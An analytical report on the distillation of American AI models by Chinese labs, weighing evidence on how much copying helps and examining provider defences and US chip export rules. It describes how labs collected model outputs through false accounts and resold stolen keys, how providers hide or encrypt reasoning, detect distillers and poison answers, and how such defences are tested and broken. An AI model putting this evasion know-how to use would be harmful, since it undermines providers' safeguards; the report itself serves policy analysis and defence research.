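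Beren Millidge, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, goes further. He argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that distilled data mainly gives the model a starting point for it. Without a teacher model, a lab could have its own model attempt each problem many times, train it on the successes and repeat, which would take some extra computing power. The lab could also hire experts to write examples. American labs already do this through companies such as Scale and Mercor, and China has plenty of experts. In his experience, labs more often struggle to build varied training tasks that the model can't pass without solving them.

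Millidge makes a good case that Chinese labs could manage without American models, but not that they would be just as fast. He calls organizing human experts expensive, slow and annoying, and the slowness would lengthen the lag. His argument is strongest for maths and code, where software can check the result.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused in February. He concluded that labs distil because they lack good data. China had no equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told him it had tried local suppliers and found their work too poor to use. He expected independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to need distillation most, while labs inside large companies could use data from the rest of the business. He predicted that losing access to American models would cause a "temporary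 setback" for some labs and little harm to the others.

Xu's account partly supports the accusers, because it suggests that some labs had tried an alternative to distillation and found it worse. That may already be changing. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand say they saw little use of outside data when they visited Chinese labs in April 2026, but by July they were hearing of new Chinese companies that sell data and training tasks. Brand also warned against believing everything the labs had told them.

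### What the September figures change

Most of these sceptical judgments predate Anthropic's September report, in which the company counted about 190 million exchanges, up from 16 million in February. In his summer article, Lambert dismissed the labs' use of Claude in RL because it involved "very small numbers of samples", but that is no longer a safe assumption. He puts a typical fine-tuning set at around a million prompts. If a coding task takes 40 exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cover almost 4 million tasks, and DeepSeek's 12.1 million would cover about 300,000. DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic would have been enough to grade 160,000 attempts about 75 times over, although Anthropic says DeepSeek mostly wanted reasoning traces.

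Lambert also argued that labs couldn't afford to use Fable as a grader. That may be true, but they can use cheaper models, and many labs avoided paying list price for Claude by using shared subscriptions or resellers with stolen keys.

His other reasons don't depend on the number of exchanges. RL needs the student model's own attempts, and more text from Claude can't replace them. More exchanges also don't make open-weight models worse teachers. Once a lab has a few million good examples, more of the same probably adds little.

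The growth in traffic is some evidence for the accusers, though. Chinese labs can measure whether Claude's answers improve their models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot collected far more answers after Anthropic exposed the two labs. They must have thought the answers were worth the cost, but the cost was low, so the benefit needn't have been large.

In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) is sceptical about how much distillation helps, because Anthropic's February count showed far fewer exchanges from DeepSeek than from MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models were among the strongest in China. The July figures show a burst of traffic from DeepSeek, but they don't refute this argument because DeepSeek had already released V4 in April. However, the comparison assumes that Anthropic saw most of what DeepSeek collected, and it leaves out OpenAI's and Google's models. Sokhansanj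 wants the government evaluators at CAISI to test whether distilling from open-weight models can provide the same benefit, which would be far more informative than another count of exchanges.

Xu's division of the labs has held up less well. He wrote that Anthropic hadn't caught any lab inside a big company distilling its models, but it has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi of doing so. He may still be right that such labs could manage without distillation. Alibaba has more money and staff than the independent labs, so its heavy use of Claude doesn't necessarily mean it needed Claude more. But it evidently still wanted Claude's help with coding and long tasks, despite having its own shopping and business data.

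### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

Chinese officials say that the whole industry distils, and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports an American example. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays the newspaper's claim that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model, Inkling. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines did the pretraining independently and used Kimi's data to start the fine-tuning.

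Thinking Machines, an American lab, found the outputs of Moonshot's K2.5 useful enough to train on. But it didn't need false accounts to get them, because Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights, so the example doesn't address the complaint about deception.

Inkling also partly supports the sceptics on the size of the effect. The sceptics say a good open-weight model can supply the cold start, and Kimi did so for Inkling. A Chinese lab without access to Claude could presumably use Kimi in the same way. Inkling also did not reach the frontier despite having a strong teacher, and Lambert and Brand describe it as a trillion-parameter model with decent but not leading scores.

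The accusers can reply that K2.5 may be a good teacher partly because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, in which case some of Claude's skill reached Inkling through K2.5. Open-weight teachers would then depend to some extent on American models and might improve more slowly without them.

### An API as a substitute for chips

A leading lab needs a lot of computing power to make a model solve harder problems, because it has to search for solutions. The blogger addxorrol (2026), who objects to the term "distillation" for training on another model's output, explains why followers need less. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 1 per cent of the time needs hundreds or thousands of attempts to produce a useful variety of solutions. Once the lab has trained the model to solve such problems reliably, any customer can ask it for a solution. If the improved model succeeds four times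 in five, a follower needs about 13 requests to get ten solutions, while the leader needed about 1,000 attempts.

Lambert, in Interconnects, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". A lab in China can get round an access ban far more easily than it can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips and set them up. It can also pay for an API as it goes, without committing a large sum to a data centre. His own team also didn't own enough chips for Olmo 3, so it turned to a supercomputer and cloud credits, and used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data.

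Even the largest known campaign took fairly little chip time. If a chip generates 500 tokens a second while serving many customers at once, Claude's answers in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took about 42,000 chip-hours at 500 tokens each, or about 840,000 at 10,000 tokens each. Processing the requests would add to both figures. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3 in 2024, so generating the answers took between 1.5 and 30 per cent as much chip time as that training run. That much chip time alone wouldn't make up for a tenfold shortage of chips, so most of the value must come from the search and training that had already gone into Claude.

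That larger saving is harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many training tokens, but treats this as an upper limit on the saving because distillation was only part of the method. It also found that MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so distillation evidently hasn't let them skip the research.

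### What the $5.6 million covered

In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 for $5.6 million. The Wire China's *DeepSeek’s Lesson* (2025) recounts how this figure and R1's low prices sent technology shares down and started a debate about whether US chip export limits were working. The NSA, CISA and FBI now object that the figure leaves out the cost of distilled data.

DeepSeek's claimed training cost of $5.576 million covers only chip time. In its technical report, the company multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took nearly all of those hours, and post-training only about 5,000. The figure excludes salaries and the price of any data, distilled or not.

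Buying distilled data would have added little to the total, though. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o output. At that price, even 20 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, would have cost about $200,000, or less than 4 per cent of DeepSeek's figure.

The agencies' phrase "true cost", which SecureWorld quotes, makes more sense if it means what American companies spent to create the teacher models. Wildeford and Bearman cite Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. But a customer's costs don't normally include the supplier's research budget, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of the $18 billion to count toward V3.

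The figure for V3's training cost misled people mainly because they compared one training run with American companies' whole budgets. V3 was still cheap to train, but distillation isn't the only possible reason. In their January 2025 article *DeepSeek*, Heim and Huang found V3's low use of computing power unsurprising, because training methods become more efficient every year.

### Whether chip controls still work

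The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Heim and Huang argued that DeepSeek's success couldn't yet show that the policy had failed. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the original limits, and for DeepSeek's purposes it performed about as well as the H100 sold in America. Washington didn't tighten the rules until October 2023, and Chinese companies could still use the chips they already had.

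Anthropic also cites distillation in defence of the controls. It argues that people see rapid Chinese progress and wrongly conclude that clever engineering has overcome the controls, when much of the progress came from American models. Wildeford and Bearman compare this mistake to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers overestimated Soviet missile production. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so restricting chips limits distillation too.

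This could well be true, but it is almost impossible to test in this form, because Anthropic could take slow Chinese progress as evidence that the controls work and fast progress as evidence that distillation is hiding how well they work. Anthropic would need to estimate what Chinese labs could do without outputs from American models before the labs' progress could count for or against the policy.

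Others see distillation as a weakness in the controls. Reuters suggests in NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on their American rivals' capabilities. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank where Bearman works, also warns that distillation could make the controls less effective.

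Both sides can be right, because a lab needs its own chips to use the outputs it collects. In the invented example below, a lab has 100 units of computing power. American teacher models triple what it gets from each unit, while open-weight teacher models alone would double it.

| Policy | Lab's own computing power | Gain from teachers | Effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 100 | × 3 | 300 |
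| Block access to American models | 100 | × 2 | 200 |
| Halve the lab's chips | 50 | × 3 | 150 |
| Both measures | 50 | × 2 | 100 |

In this example, distillation weakens chip controls, because a lab with half its chips still does better with American teachers than without them. But distillation multiplies the lab's own computing power and can't replace it, so halving the chips still halves the total. Losing half the chips also hurts more than losing American models, which fits Lambert's view that restricting chip sales would be "far more impactful". That ranking depends on how good the remaining teachers are. If the lab had no other useful teacher, blocking American models would reduce the total to 100 and hurt more than losing half the chips.

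Lambert's other reason is practical. He thinks distillation is almost impossible to stop completely when labs can spread their requests over so many accounts, whereas chips are physical goods. Xu reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side. He expects China to build a data industry much more easily than the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

But Chinese labs get around chip controls too. Lambert and Brand believe that these labs got many more chips in the six to nine months before July 2026, through smuggling and through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Brand adds that Meituan, the food-delivery company that makes the LongCat model, says it trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese labs also have far fewer customers to serve than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for training.

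These are informed guesses, but the labs may have had far more computing power in the spring and summer of 2026, when the largest distillation campaigns took place. That would be another explanation for their rapid improvement in those months. Moonshot, at least, seems to depend heavily on chips abroad. According to The Business Times, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The extra six months would equal many estimates of the entire lag.

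## What happens when access is cut

If American models' answers save a Chinese lab several months, losing access to them should delay the lab by about that long. American companies spent much of 2026 making their models harder to distil, and the first reports of delays at Chinese labs appeared in November. The delays are close to a direct test of how much distillation helps, but the US government restricted the same labs' access to chips that month, which may also have contributed to the delays.

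### What each defence withholds

The oldest defence is to hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows customers only summaries of its reasoning models' reasoning, and Anthropic said in September that Claude now summarizes its reasoning too. As noted earlier, hiding the reasoning hinders a student model much more in maths than in coding.

Anthropic also keeps Claude's full reasoning encrypted, and with Fable 5.1 it added a protection called preserved thinking. In a long conversation, a customer's software usually resends the earlier messages with every new request. Preserved thinking stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that came before a piece of Claude's reasoning, which blocks a common way of getting at the encrypted text. Anthropic hasn't said how much less reasoning the labs have collected since.

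Detection limits how many answers a lab can collect and for how long. Anthropic looks for accounts that belong to reseller networks and tries to trace them to one organization to ban them together. It has also trained classifiers to recognize requests typical of distillation, and it blocks those requests. Customers who seem to be reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country may have to prove their identity. A ban does little harm to a lab that has already collected the answers it needs, since the lab keeps them. It does more harm if the lab's training method needs fresh feedback on the student model's latest attempts.

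A provider can also keep answering a suspected distiller but make the answers less useful for training. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) describes one such measure. A leak of Claude Code's source code showed that the API can add descriptions of made-up tools to the instructions Claude receives. Training on the resulting transcripts would presumably teach the student model about tools that don't exist. Researchers have proposed going further by rewriting the reasoning or inserting wrong answers. But if the provider suspects the wrong customer, an honest user gets worse answers without knowing it.

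### Laboratory tests of altered answers

In March 2026, Jiang compared nine ways of altering a teacher's answers, using the small Qwen models described earlier. For each, he measured how well a student trained on the altered answers did and how much worse the teacher's answers became for ordinary users. The table gives five of the ten results. The maths scores are for MATH-500 and the coding scores for HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems.

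| Change to the teacher's answers | Student's maths | Student's coding | Teacher's maths, as users would see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
| 30 per cent of answers deliberately wrong | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 |

Most of the changes hurt users more than the student. When 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, the teacher's maths score fell by 18 points and the student's by about one, although the student also became slightly worse at conversation. The changes hardly affected the student's coding, which is a problem for the providers because coding is allegedly among the skills the Chinese labs wanted most.

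Removing the reasoning left the student worse at maths than it had been before any distillation. But the teacher's score of 12.6 is oddly low, because deleting the working after a model has solved a problem should not make its final answer less accurate. The deletion probably spoiled many of the answers too, so the student may have got worse partly because it trained on bad ones. American providers let the model reason in full and then return an intact answer, so their customers keep the accuracy and a student probably loses less than it did in Jiang's test.

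Ma, Yeoh and colleagues got a much stronger effect in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). They had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it was harder to learn from but still led to a correct answer. Another model proposed instructions for the rewriter, and the researchers scored each one by how much it hurt a few small test students. With the best instruction, students of 1 to 3 billion parameters scored below 20 per cent on two sets of maths problems. The largest drop, compared with training on the original reasoning, was 61.3 per cent, and more capable students lost more.

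Users seemed to lose nothing, and the teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 per cent on school-level problems and 22 per cent on competition problems, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion parameters, while the teacher had 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no better one to correct it, and would also have to pay for a second model to process every answer. Accuracy scores also don't measure whether a person can still follow the rewritten reasoning.

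A serious lab would test the student, notice that training had made it worse, and discard both the student and the data. With such a defence in place, the lab would lose at most the gain it would otherwise have made, plus the cost of collecting the answers. A score below 20 per cent therefore exaggerates what a lab stands to lose.

The results also depend on what the researchers assume about the distiller. Libon and colleagues distinguish the number of requests a distiller can make from the number of different questions it has, because good new questions are expensive to write but asking the same one again is cheap. Jiang, Ma and most others in the field assume the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. When Libon and colleagues made small, realistic changes to these assumptions for one published defence, their conclusion about whether the defence worked changed.

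The distillers in these experiments were also tiny. Jiang's distiller collected 10,000 answers, while Anthropic attributes about 15,000 times as many exchanges to Alibaba. Detection probably makes altered answers more effective, since each banned account leaves a lab with fewer requests. But neither Jiang nor Ma tested a student model close to the size of a Chinese flagship model, or the long agentic tasks that the labs are said to have collected.

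### Measures from Washington

The US government has so far acted more forcefully on chips than on distillation itself. Its April memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4, is addressed to federal agencies and doesn't by itself prohibit Chinese labs or resellers from doing anything. A Senate bill from Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim would use sanctions against distillation, and other members of Congress have their own bills. The release of Kimi K3 made the subject more urgent, and Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in August, in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, that it had squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

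Chinese developers also worry that Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, a source at a leading lab told Nikkei Asia, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The labs would then lose American users, but the restrictions wouldn't stop them from collecting answers from American models.

Another threat is the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. Some American analysts want to use export restrictions against labs that distil, but the Commerce Department's recent threat concerns its new chip rule. The department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule and may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

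That rule took effect on 19 November. American companies already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad, as the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in May (BIS, 2026). But a Chinese lab could still rent time on someone else's chips, in Malaysia for example. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will give a company headquartered in China more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked data centres count as one, and the rule also covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf.

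Training a model like DeepSeek's V3 on 750 such chips would take about five months. K3 has four times as many parameters as V3, so a lab could hardly train K3's successor on 750 rented chips alone.

BIS will decide each licence application case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule isn't a complete ban. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get permission, VOA reports. The rule was in force at the start of December, but many existing arrangements could legally continue.

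### The delays of late 2026

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was late and that Moonshot's next major model might be too. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the report, adds that Moonshot had found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models harder to distil and had begun using Google's and Meta's instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, The Information reported that DeepSeek was also struggling with the new defences.

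| Reported effect | Cause given | Who says so | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November date, and Zhipu aims for the end of the year | Partly, better safeguards against distillation | One unnamed person, in The Business Times | Had happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | The new limits on computing power | The same person | Forecast |
| Moonshot's major releases come at least 12 months apart instead of six | Complete loss of overseas computing power | A person familiar with Moonshot, in VOA | Forecast, if the loss happens |
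| Moonshot turns to Google's and Meta's models | Safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic | GSMinfo, from Reuters | Had happened |

The sources attribute part of a past delay of a month or two to losing access to American models' outputs. They expect losing chips to delay Zhipu by a few months and Moonshot by at least six, but these forecasts come from people whose companies would suffer under the rule.

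The chip rule is unlikely to explain all of Zhipu's original delay. GLM-5.5 missed its planned release month just as the rule took effect, and some of the data centres that rent to Chinese companies had three more months to get permission, although some suppliers may have pulled back early. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' source gave the safeguards as a reason for the existing delay and the chip rule as a reason for a further one.

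GLM-5.5 might have been late even without either restriction. It has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Zhipu released that week, and training runs of that size can easily fall behind schedule. The source said only that safeguards were "partly" responsible.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly disrupt post-training, so they should soon slow the release of intermediate models between flagships. Limits on remote computing power, he said, mainly affect the large pretraining runs that new flagships need.

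The November releases don't fit this pattern very well. Zhipu released GLM-5.4, an update built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, on 23 November, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro by the end of the month. The late model was the flagship. The updates might have been better if they had been trained on more of Claude's answers, but we can't tell that from their release dates.

Their scores don't settle the question either. Tom's Hardware reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. But the index had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, and the American models had improved.

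The stages of training may also be less separate at Zhipu than Chan's distinction suggests. Anthropic thinks Zhipu probably used the data it prepared with Claude throughout training. A shortage of such data could delay a flagship model too, especially near the end of training. According to Reuters' source, Zhipu still hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 by the end of the year.

At Moonshot, the evidence points more clearly to chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3. Moonshot would normally release its next major model, Kimi K4, in January 2027, but it might now not arrive until the middle of that year. GSMinfo says that Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe, where the rule also applies.

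Most Chinese labs probably depend less on rented chips than Moonshot does. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. If the effective computing power behind the best models grew tenfold a year, as in the earlier invented example, a lab that lost a quarter of its computing power would be set back by only about six weeks. Moonshot expects to lose at least six months, so either it rents far more than a quarter of its computing power or the person who gave the six-month estimate was pessimistic.

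### Two restrictions at once

When a lab loses rented chips and access to American models' answers at about the same time, an outsider sees only the combined effect. In the earlier example of a lab with 100 units of computing power, losing its American teacher models and half its chips cut its effective computing power to a third. Someone who knew only the combined drop couldn't tell which loss contributed more.

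Losing access to a teacher model and losing access to chips can also make each other worse. Without a teacher model's outputs for the cold start, a lab needs more chips for reinforcement learning, and a lab with fewer chips has more to gain from those outputs.

Even without the chip rule, a delay would be a poor measure of how much distillation helps a lab. When Anthropic bans a lab's accounts, the lab's programmers also lose Claude as an engineering tool. If that slows them down, the delay overstates the value of Claude's answers as training data. Hiding Claude's reasoning doesn't have this side effect, so a delay caused by that alone would be better evidence.

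A delay can also understate the effect of losing access to American models. Moonshot reportedly switched from distilling OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to distilling Google's and Meta's, so any delay it had would show the value of the first pair over the second, not the value of American models as a whole. A lab can also avoid a delay by paying for more human experts, computing power or training tasks. The Business Times notes that the restrictions threaten the labs' ability to build competitive models cheaply, so part of the damage may appear as higher spending rather than later releases.

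Comparing the labs could help show whether losing American models' answers or losing chips matters more. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors. DeepSeek should slow down about as much as Moonshot if the answers matter more, but Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek if the chips do.

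But the difference between the labs may be smaller than Triolo suggests. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The new rule may still delay Zhipu, despite its work with Huawei.

The weeks before 17 February should also be informative, because the labs have already lost much of their access to answers from American models, while many of the chips they rent are still legally available. But models released in those weeks will have trained for months, partly on answers collected before the defences improved. After February, any effect of distillation will be harder to see. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can't, the chip shortage could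 slow the labs so much that the effect of losing American answers is hard to detect.

### Models that were never on sale

A provider can also withhold a model from the start. Anthropic has offered Mythos Preview only to selected customers since April 2026 and says it has seen no distillation attempts on that model or its successor, Mythos 5. If Chinese labs depend on copying, matching Mythos should take them longer than matching models they could query.

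The result is not yet clear. K3 was still about four points below scaling01's estimate of Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index. Chinese labs have never taken longer than 9.4 months to match an American record on that index, and they will exceed that if they haven't matched Mythos by about 19 January 2027. If a Chinese model matches it sooner, copying Mythos itself evidently wasn't necessary. If it takes much longer, the accusers will have some support, but by then the chip rule will be another possible reason for the delay.

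General ability is also a weak test because Mythos was ahead of everything on sale for only about two months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic distilled Fable from Mythos, as scaling01 suspects, a lab that couldn't query Mythos could learn some of the same skills from Fable.

Cyber skills are a better test because Anthropic restricts them even in the models it sells. The results described earlier are mixed, since K3 trailed most in cyber but GLM-5.2 trailed less in cyber than overall.

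K3 was also tested only a few months after Mythos appeared, and Moonshot may have worked less on cyber than on coding. A better comparison would be between GLM-5.3 and Mythos, because Anthropic says Zhipu collected cyber answers from weaker American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 performed about as well as those weaker models on cyber tasks and well below Mythos, that would be good evidence that the labs depend on the models they can query.

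OpenAI's o1 is an earlier case of restricted access, because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning from the start. OpenAI believes that DeepSeek obtained some of that reasoning anyway, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any worked examples, nearly matched R1 in maths. DeepSeek therefore seems to have matched o1's reasoning ability largely through its own reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer could check.
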